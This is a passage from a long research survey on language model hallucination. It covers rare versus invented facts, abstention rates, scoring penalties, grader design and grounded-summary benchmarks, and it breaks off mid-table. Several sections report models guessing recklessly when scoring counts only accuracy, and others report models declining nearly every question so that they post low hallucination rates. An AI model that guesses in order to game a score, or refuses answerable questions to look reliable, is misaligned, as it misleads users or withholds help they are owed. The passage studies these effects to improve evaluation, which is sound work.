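The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, where it was already poor. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so a small part of the drop may reflect a weaker model overall. The experiment is still much stronger evidence than a correlation, because it compares results on the same questions with only the training text changed.

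Both studies counted only correct answers. They show that a model knows less about rare facts, but not whether it guesses or abstains when it doesn't know.

### When models can say "unsure"

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) also measured abstentions in *Head-to-Tail*. They wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general topics, and told models to answer briefly or say "unsure". They ranked the subjects by popularity and divided them into head, torso and tail groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The head contains only 767 film titles, while the tail contains about 7.5 million. Each template supplied the same number of questions for every group.

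The last three columns below are calculated from the published figures. Wrong answers include partially correct ones.

| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempted answers | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% | 20% |
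| Llama 2 70B, head | 16% | 30% | 54% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13% | 33% | 54% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6% | 39% | 55% | 86% | 41% |

On rarer subjects, GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers and Meta's Llama 2 gave more. The reason is easier to see if we split the overall error rate in a different way from before:

overall error rate = share of questions attempted × error rate among attempted answers

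When they attempted an answer, both models were wrong more often on tail questions than on head questions. But GPT-4 attempted 64% of the head questions and only 35% of the tail questions, so it gave fewer wrong answers in the tail despite its lower accuracy there. Llama 2 attempted nearly as many tail questions as head questions, so it gave more wrong answers in the tail.

Other models fit this pattern. LLaMA 65B almost never said "unsure", and its overall error rate rose from 74% on head questions to 91% on tail questions. Flan-T5 11B declined to answer about three-quarters of all questions, and its error rate fell from 24% to 17% from head to tail. Rarer facts can therefore raise or lower the overall error rate, depending on how much more often the model abstains.

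### What newer models have changed

Newer models have stored far more of the obscure facts in Wikipedia, but they often fail to recall them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to just before the answer and asked it to fill in the answer. They then asked about the same fact without the passage.

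GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the pages. The last row is calculated from the reported gains.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

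For these facts, limited storage explains only a small part of the gap between popular and obscure subjects. Most of the gap comes from failures to recall stored facts, and reasoning closes much of it. The storage test may overestimate how much a model has stored, because a passage about the subject can help the model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

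Every fact in that experiment comes from Wikipedia, so even the obscure ones are relatively prominent. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) included more obscure facts, with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some asked for a little-known computer scientist's field and one real example of their work or connections, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these when the scientist had only 10 to 50 citations.

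Li also compared 100 open-weight models by release date. At a given size, newer models got no more of these facts right than older ones, while larger models got more right. Better training methods have let small models catch up with older, larger ones on reasoning tests, but Li found no sign of this for these facts. Li estimates that refusals can lower a cautious model's accuracy by tens of percentage points.

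### Obscure works and invented ones

A model can't know anything about a painting or paper that doesn't exist, so invented items are a useful extreme. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares them with real but obscure items in an experiment with 350 short questions, separate from the long conversations that make up most of the benchmark.

The experiment used artworks and research papers. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists and had appeared in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. One of these papers, about people who donated plasma after COVID-19, had six. One invented paper was titled "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials". The question templates covered a paper's author, publication date or journal, and an artwork's artist or medium. There were 50 questions for each combination of field and type of item. The remaining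 150 questions, on geography, history and science, had no matching sets of real and invented items.

In both fields, models abstained more on the invented items and hallucinated more about the real ones. This happened even though any substantive answer about an invented paper is a hallucination, while an answer about a real one has some chance of being right.

Reasoning had opposite effects in two families of models. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning, especially on the real items. In the DeepSeek family, the reasoning model abstained less than the standard one. Fan and colleagues suggest that "effective thinking" makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. That explanation is hard to test without a measure of effective thinking that doesn't depend on how often the model abstains.

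With 50 questions in a group, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only large differences mean much. It is also unclear how closely the questions matched across groups. The published examples include questions about an artwork's dimensions and the gallery that represents it, but neither is in the published list of templates. A model may be more likely to guess a year than a DOI, the long code that identifies a paper. If the real items had more of the guessable questions, that alone would widen the gap.

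Fan and colleagues hypothesize that partial familiarity explains the result. An invented item doesn't appear in the training text, so the model has little to build an answer from. An obscure real item appears occasionally, which puts the model in a "dangerous middle zone" where a guess might be right. OpenAI's example of a model that knows a little Māori illustrates the same idea.

### Invented, rare and common concepts

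*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) tested invented concepts on a much larger scale. Jung and Gonen made more than 60,000 concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real names and technical terms. They then searched for each in Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and kept only those with no exact match.

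Each model was asked whether a concept exists, what it means, and what date and place are associated with it. The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model did not abstain. The table gives the rates for a sample of 1,200 invented names of events, creative works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | Where is it, or where did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 4% |
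| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 48% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 15% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 85% |

The wording of a question can matter more than the concept it asks about. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted only 5% of the invented names as real when asked directly whether they existed. But the model gave a place for 80% of them when the question took their existence for granted. The templates in HalluHard also take existence for granted, so wording alone does not explain why models abstained more on that test's invented items.

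To compare these results with those for real concepts, Jung and Gonen counted each concept's exact matches in Dolma across four capitalization patterns. They classed concepts with at most 15 matches as rare and those with at least 500 as common. Most models abstained more often on invented concepts than on common ones. The three that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, also tended to abstain more than the other models on common ones. Part of their low hallucination rate therefore comes from a general tendency to abstain rather than from recognizing invented concepts.

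Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of concepts, abstention on invented concepts correlated more strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322). The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but declined to give it a date or place. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests.

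The correlation shows only that models that abstain more often on invented concepts tend to abstain more often on rare ones, not that the two rates are equal. If three models abstained on 30%, 50% and 90% of invented concepts and on 10%, 30% and 70% of rare ones, the correlation would be perfect, even though each model attempted 20 percentage points more of the rare concepts. So the result is compatible with HalluHard's finding that models guess more about obscure real items. The experiment also didn't measure whether answers about real concepts were right, so it can't show how often models hallucinated about them.

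An abstention can itself contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found 23 that made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent, which is 17.2% of all 64 abstentions. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly flagged the "Delta Air train crash" as doubtful but added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen marked that claim as a hallucination. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. A grader that records only whether a response abstained would miss all of these errors.

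### Is partial familiarity the worst case?

The overall error rate is low for very familiar facts because most answers are right. For invented items, every attempted answer is wrong, so the error rate equals the share of questions attempted. The error rate can be highest for partly familiar facts only if a model declines questions about wholly unfamiliar items much more reliably than questions about slightly familiar ones.

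The comparison in HalluHard is the best evidence that some models do. Li gives an example from a series of informal checks on Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest and accepted the question, but it lacked the details to answer and invented the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

However, models also invent answers about things they cannot have seen. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about made-up people and things, such as which instrument a person played. Some models, such as Google's Gemma 7B, often made up an answer. The rate depended strongly on the kind of fact. The better a simple linear rule could convert a model's internal representation of a subject into an answer, the more often the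 model tended to give one, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Such a rule produces an answer for any name, even if the model has learned nothing about that person.

Rates are even higher for software. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of 17 models on programming requests, models made up details for 94% of plausible but nonexistent packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code. The figure was 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java functions. Asking for code that uses a package implies that the package exists, which may make models less likely to dispute it. Misspelled names of real packages, which are close to familiar names, fooled the models only about a seventh as often as invented names did.

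Head-to-Tail allows a rough check on whether errors peak in the middle, because Sun and colleagues also report results for the most popular tenth of the head questions:

| Overall error rate | Top tenth of head | Whole head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21.4% | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.7% | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |

GPT-4's errors may peak slightly within the head, though the initial rise is small enough to be chance. They then clearly decline. Llama 2's errors rise steadily. The tail includes both moderately obscure and almost unknown subjects, so a peak within it could also go unnoticed.

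The shape depends on how readily a model answers when it doesn't know. A model that nearly always answers will make more errors as facts get rarer. A model that knows the common facts and declines the unknown ones has a low error rate at both ends, so its errors must peak somewhere in between. Partial familiarity is therefore a plausible worst case only for cautious models.

For the same reason, two ways to make a benchmark harder can have opposite effects on a model's overall error rate. Dropping questions that the model answers correctly, as Artificial Analysis did when it removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, always raises the rate. Adding more obscure questions can lower it, as GPT-4's results show.

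### Popularity is only a proxy

All these experiments need a measure of how familiar a fact is to a model, and most use the popularity of the fact's subject. Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by page views, partly because counting mentions in training text takes enormous computing power and companies often keep that text private. But facts about a famous person can be obscure. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, how often the subject was mentioned did not predict accuracy.

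Even counts of documents that mention both the subject and the answer are imprecise. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 such documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. The counts in PhantomBench are cruder because they cover only the concept's name. They also come from Dolma, which was the training text for only one of the eight models compared. That mismatch may not matter much, because the rankings of questions by number of relevant documents were very similar across five large collections of text, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. The theoretical minimum error rate depends on which facts are missing from a model's training text, and none of these counts can establish that for a commercial model.

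A fact's popularity can also be only part of the reason a model gets it wrong. In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 had to name the author of *Choke*, a novel from 1996. The correct answer was Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who later wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The error depends on the shared title as well as the older book's obscurity. Li removed questions with ambiguous names for this reason.

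*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between scientists, with fame measured by page views, page length and external links. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one version of Claude, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The errors therefore do not come simply from a bias toward famous names. The paper attributes them to specific associations, such as a link between a scientist and an award, that override a detail in the question.

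Only one of these experiments, the retraining by Kandpal and colleagues, changed how often facts appeared in training, and it measured only accuracy. The evidence that rarity affects abstention comes from comparing different subjects, which can differ in other ways besides how often they appear in training data.

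## How permission to abstain changes the rate

A tester can change a model's hallucination rate without changing the questions, by changing what the model gains or loses if it says "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 21% of SimpleQA's questions when it saw only the question. When the researchers told it never to abstain, it gave wrong answers to 77% of them, although its knowledge was the same.

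### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The last column below shows the scoring applied to a guess with a 30% chance of being right.

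| Penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for a 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

The first row shows plain accuracy. Even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model gets the highest expected accuracy by never abstaining. The second row shows the net score.

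A tester can create the same incentives by giving credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The penalty for wrong answers matters most on hard tests, because more of a model's answers fall below the threshold. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right about facts it knows well and a 30% chance on everything else. An easy test has 80 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second, and a hard test has 30 and 70. With a penalty of one point, the model should decline 20 questions on the easy test and 70 on the hard one.

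| | Easy test, answers everything | Easy test, declines below 50% | Hard test, answers everything | Hard test, declines below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 72 | 48 | 27 |
| Wrong | 22 | 8 | 52 | 3 |
| Abstained | 0 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Net score | 56 | 64 | −4 | 24 |

If the score counts only accuracy, declining weak guesses lowers the model's score by 6 points on the easy test and 21 on the hard one. If each error also carries a one-point penalty, declining them raises the score by 8 points on the easy test and 28 on the hard one. The scoring also determines which test produces more hallucinations. A model that answers everything is wrong more often on the hard test (52% against 22%), while one that declines its weak guesses is wrong more often on the easy test (8% against 3%).

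This model knows its own chances exactly, which real models do not.

### Two small models with similar accuracy

In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had almost the same accuracy, but o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half, to only 26%. Per 100 questions, they would score as follows at different penalties:

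| Penalty | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 |

The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.04 points, so o4-mini scores higher only if wrong answers are barely penalized. But gpt-5-thinking-mini also answered too readily. Fewer than half of the answers it gave were right, so its score is negative at a penalty of one point.

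*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* repeated the comparison, and o4-mini was again more accurate than GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%. It then told both models to make their best guess whenever they were unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed at about 20% because it had been guessing all along, so its earlier lead had come from its readiness to guess.

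The same figures give a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. When told to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right, so around 9% of the extra guesses were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction.

### Telling the model how it will be graded

Scoring also affects which methods for reducing hallucination developers adopt. The researchers tested this with a simple consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise, the response became "I don't know".

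They ran the check with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. They call a question that includes the rule an open rubric. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then the score with it. A score of 100 means every answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
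| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a stated rule, the check cut wrong answers by about two-thirds for the first three models and by a third for Claude. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%. But the check also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried (0, 1, 3 and 9).

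The gain in accuracy when the scoring rule is stated is less impressive than it looks, because the accuracy columns compare two different methods. With the rule stated, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, since abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized. A developer can make that change only by knowing the scoring in advance, which is the researchers' point.

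Although the researchers don't stress it, the table also shows that the check alone did at least about as well as telling the model the penalty for an error. Stating that rule raised GPT-5's net score by 13 points, while the check raised it by 23. For Gemini the gains were 3 and 9 points, and for Grok and Claude the two approaches were about equal. The check never mentions the scoring, but it requires two answers and a comparison for every question.

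### Scores below zero

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have done better by declining every question. The reason is clearer if we rewrite the score as

score = share attempted × (1 + *L*) × (share of attempted answers that are right − *L* / (1 + *L*))

The sign of the score depends only on the last bracket. A model scores above zero at a penalty of 3 only if more than 75% of the answers it gives are right, and at a penalty of 9 only if more than 90% are. Before the researchers stated any rule, Gemini had the highest accuracy of the four models, with about 72% of its attempted answers right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough to reach the accuracy needed for a positive score.

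The researchers read this as strong overconfidence. At a penalty of 9, errors in the answer key could explain some of the result. If about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, as OpenAI estimated, they could account for nearly a third of the 10% error rate that this penalty allows. Faulty questions matter much less at a penalty of 3.

A model can also fail because it doesn't apply the rule at all, however confident it is in its answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on three training stages of each of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the rule set a 75% threshold, they abstained on an average of 20% of 500 questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the abstention rate rose to 91%.

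Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should make a model abstain more, or at least no less. Instead, abstentions fell by 0.8 points with the added line mentioning abstaining and by 5.5 points without it. Even when Moon stated no scoring rule, the line raised abstentions from 4% to 54%. These models responded to the mention of abstaining but largely failed to adjust for the stakes.

They also declined far too often. With the added line and the 50% threshold, they answered only about 7% of the questions. A separate filter that estimated each answer's chance of being right could release 46% of the answers at the same threshold, and 71% of those were correct. Moon calibrated that filter on the same questions, which makes its results look better than they should, but the gap between 7% and 46% is still large.

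The four frontier models responded to the stated penalty much better than Moon's small models did. Still, the wording effect is large enough to warrant caution about any test whose prompt invites models to decline, as AA-Omniscience's does. Rewording that invitation could change the hallucination rate on the same questions.

### The same match rate, half the hallucinations

Models also differ in how often they abstain when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about random subjects from Wikidata. Each question called for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. An automatic filter sorted the responses into abstentions, responses that matched the subject's Wikipedia description, and hallucinations about the subject.

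Two small models matched the description equally often:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the description | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempted responses | 43.64% | 60.21% |
| Conditional hallucination rate (calculated) | 49% | 96% |

Gemma's rate is about twice Llama's as a share of all responses, but only about 1.4 times as high among attempted ones.

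Robertson and colleagues take the equal match rates as a sign that Llama and Gemma have equally broad knowledge, which is roughly right at best. Llama attempted 69% of the questions and Gemma 97%, and Llama would probably have matched a few more descriptions if it had attempted the rest. The filter also agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

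Three models declined about half the questions or more: gpt-oss-20b (56%), GPT-5-mini (50%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49%). Abstaining was least useful for gpt-oss-20b, which declined the most but still hallucinated on 50% of the questions it attempted, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 8% for GPT-5-mini.

Even well-chosen abstentions leave users with fewer answers. GPT-5-mini hallucinated on about 4% of all the questions, compared with 11% for GPT-4.1, which almost never declined. But GPT-5-mini gave a matching response to only 46% of the questions, compared with 89% for GPT-4.1. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

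### Low rates that mean little

A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, and would have ranked fourth on AA-Omniscience at launch. No real model did that, but one may have come close since. In September 2026, the results page run by Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, with the lowest conditional rate, 1%. A model could get that rate by answering 2 questions in 100 correctly and 1 wrongly and declining the other 97. A model that small can't store many expert-level facts, so it almost certainly declined nearly every question.

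A model doesn't need to judge its own knowledge to lower its rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that withholding answers at random is enough. Take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right when it answers them all:

| | Answers everything | Declines half at random | Declines 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones | Declines everything |
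|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 40 / 0 | 30 / 20 / 50 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Overall error rate | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 40% | 40% | 17% | undefined |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 100% | 29% | 20% | 0% |
| Net score | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Random refusals halve the overall error rate and cut the conditional rate by 71 points, but the error rate among attempted answers stays the same and the net score falls. The conditional rate is the easiest of the four measures to improve this way, and random refusals lower it almost as much as selective ones do.

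A model can lower its error rate among attempted answers by answering only the easiest questions. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%. But the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. To find out which is better at abstaining, a tester has to compare them at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered.

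### Hedges, penalties and real users

Many replies fall between a flat answer and "I don't know". A reply such as "I'd guess 1987, but I'm not sure" warns the reader, but a grader with three categories has to count it as right, wrong or an abstention. The measured abstention rate can therefore depend heavily on the grading method. In Moon's data, one reasoning model's rate was 20% when a grader judged the content of each reply, but 1% when a rule looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence.

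Penalties for wrong answers also don't account for the probability a model gave to other responses. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of giving the same wrong answer. One spreads the rest of its probability over other wrong answers, and the other puts it on "I don't know". If both give the wrong answer, they lose the same number of points, although the second was much more likely to decline. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a score based on the whole distribution over possible answers, which separates the two. A tester would need access to those probabilities, or would have to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

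Making up the meaning of an acronym does less damage than making up the weight limit of an elevator, so no single value of *L* suits every question. The choice can change which of two models scores higher, as it does on AA-Omniscience. On the SimpleQA results without a stated rule, GPT-5 is 12 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy, but Claude overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches a little under one point. Testing at several penalties avoids having to pick one, but it produces several rankings.

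A more basic objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. The researchers who proposed open rubrics agree that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. They respond that students also behave differently in an exam than in conversation, and can do so because they know which one they are in. A model that is never told how its answers will be scored has to treat every situation alike.

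That is a good argument for stating the rule when the aim is to compare models' knowledge, because otherwise a model can gain accuracy by guessing more recklessly. It is a weaker argument when the aim is to measure everyday reliability. A chatbot asked about drug doses has to infer that an error would be harmful, and a test that states the penalty doesn't measure whether it can. The researchers suggest that tests could hide the rule and score each question by the likely harm of a wrong answer, though that harm is difficult to assess.

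### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training, typically with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that if answering loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer any question, including those it could get right, because the same parameters influence its decision on every question. As the model answers less often, it gives fewer right answers to reward, so training does little to reverse the decline.

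Developers usually add a term that keeps a model close to its starting point, but its effect weakens as the reward signal fades. The average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty for wrong answers made the model stop answering questions it could still solve within the first ten training steps.

The collapse can occur only if the model's average chance of being right is below *L* / (1 + *L*), so harder training questions and larger penalties both make it more likely. The proofs cover simplified models but not standard language models, so the experiments are the better evidence. To avoid the collapse, Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The developer can then withhold low-confidence answers when the model is in use.

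Zhang and colleagues tested a similar separation of answering from abstaining on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They trained each model only to answer correctly, then added a filter that withheld answers with low estimated confidence. They compared this with TruthRL, which trains models with the +1, 0 and −1 rewards. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the filtered models' error rate among attempted answers was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and they did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

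TruthRL's training to abstain made the model better at answering, but no better than a good filter at choosing which questions to decline. Of the questions TruthRL declined, 84% were ones the original model had got wrong. A filter on the original model did about as well, at 85%. Coverage was also hard to adjust. When Zhang and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, it varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

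A filter can work partly because models contain information about their limits that they don't use. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Early components of the models tended to push towards an answer, and later ones counteracted this too weakly. A small classifier that read these components made the right decision 12 percentage points more often and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. However, the unanswerable questions had no available answer, which is a different problem from a fact the model can only partly recall.

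Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning with error penalties brought no consistent gain. A selector trained separately to filter answers did better than a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 11 more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, between 4 and 5.

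Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to Natural Questions, where it scored below a model that always abstains. Moon saw the same problem with a confidence filter. When calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the filter let through too many wrong answers and scored below always abstaining at the 75% threshold. With the datasets swapped, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" instruction at the 50% threshold.

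## Supplied documents, long conversations and everyday use

Most real replies contain several facts, unlike answers to short lookup questions, and the model can often use a document or a search engine. Tests of such replies report hallucination rates per summary, claim or whole response, so these rates are not directly comparable with the share of short questions a model gets wrong.

### Summaries of a supplied document

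Developers often give a model documents to work from so that it has less to recall. Even then, models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara. For Vectara's leaderboard, models summarize articles, and a classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) compares each summary with its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags as inconsistent with the article.

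The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and leading models rarely failed on them. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives rates of 1.4% for GPT-5, 1.49% for GPT-4o, 1.69% for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.8% for GPT-4. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is about one summary in 1,000. Each rate has a sampling error of roughly ±0.7 percentage points, so the test could no longer distinguish these models.

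Vectara then replaced the articles because models had improved and could handle much longer texts. The new set has over 7,700 articles of low and high complexity, ranging from 50 to 24,000 words, according to the software company DEV.co. GPT-5's hallucination rate rose to more than 10%, at least seven times its rate on the old set. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 had become worse at summarizing, so the increase presumably comes from the change of test.

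Some of the difference may come from scoring whole summaries rather than individual claims. If one unsupported claim is enough to fail a summary, longer summaries fail more often even when each claim is just as reliable. For example, if each claim has a 0.3% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims fails 1.5% of the time and one with 35 claims fails 10%. But summaries of the new articles are unlikely to contain seven times as many claims, so models probably also make more errors per claim on the new texts.

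Mistakes by the classifier mattered more on the old set. If HHEM wrongly failed one good summary in a hundred, it would add about one percentage point to every model's rate. That would be most of GPT-5's original 1.4%, but less than a tenth of its current rate. Outsiders can't easily check how often HHEM makes such mistakes, because Vectara keeps the new articles private and the open version of the classifier may behave differently from the one used for the leaderboard.

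Fan and colleagues, who built HalluHard, object to this kind of test for a different reason. A model can fail by ignoring the instruction to use only the document, which they consider a problem of following instructions rather than a tendency to hallucinate. For example, a summary fails if it adds a true fact from the model's memory. The objection matters little to someone who needs a faithful summary of a contract, but more to someone who wants to know how often a model states something false.

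### Documents, recall and search compared

Google's FACTS tests can show how the same model performs with and without supplied information. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first, FACTS Grounding, in December 2024, with 860 public examples and 859 private ones. Each example contains a document, a request, such as one for money-saving tips, and an instruction to rely only on the document. Google later added tests of recall, web search and image description.

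The scores below are from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. They count successful responses, so higher is better.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Recall | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Web search | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Images | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

Gemini leads Claude by 46 points on recall, 11 with search and 7 with a supplied document. GPT-5 is 21 points behind Gemini on recall but slightly ahead of it with a document. How much a model has memorized is therefore a poor guide to how faithfully it uses a text, so recall tests are largely irrelevant to a company that plans to give a model its own manuals.

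Each test has its own questions, so comparing scores down a column is less useful. Gemini scored lower with a document than from memory, but the document tasks may be harder, so this doesn't mean that documents made it less accurate.

Subtracting a score from 100% does not give a hallucination rate, because abstentions also lower the recall score. Hacks/Hackers concludes from Gemini's overall score of 68.8% that the model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. Refusals probably make up much of the 69% that Claude Opus 4.5 missed on recall, since it declined a third of SimpleQA's questions.

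### Long answers about familiar subjects

Two other tests, LongFact and FActScore, require long answers and count the claims in them. LongFact's questions cover details of broad concepts or of particular people, places and things, and FActScore's prompts call for biographies of notable people. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on both, it used its earlier model o3 to list the factual claims in each response, look them up on the web in batches of ten, and mark each one true, false or unsure.

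The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, except in the last row, which counts SimpleQA questions. The long-answer figures come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
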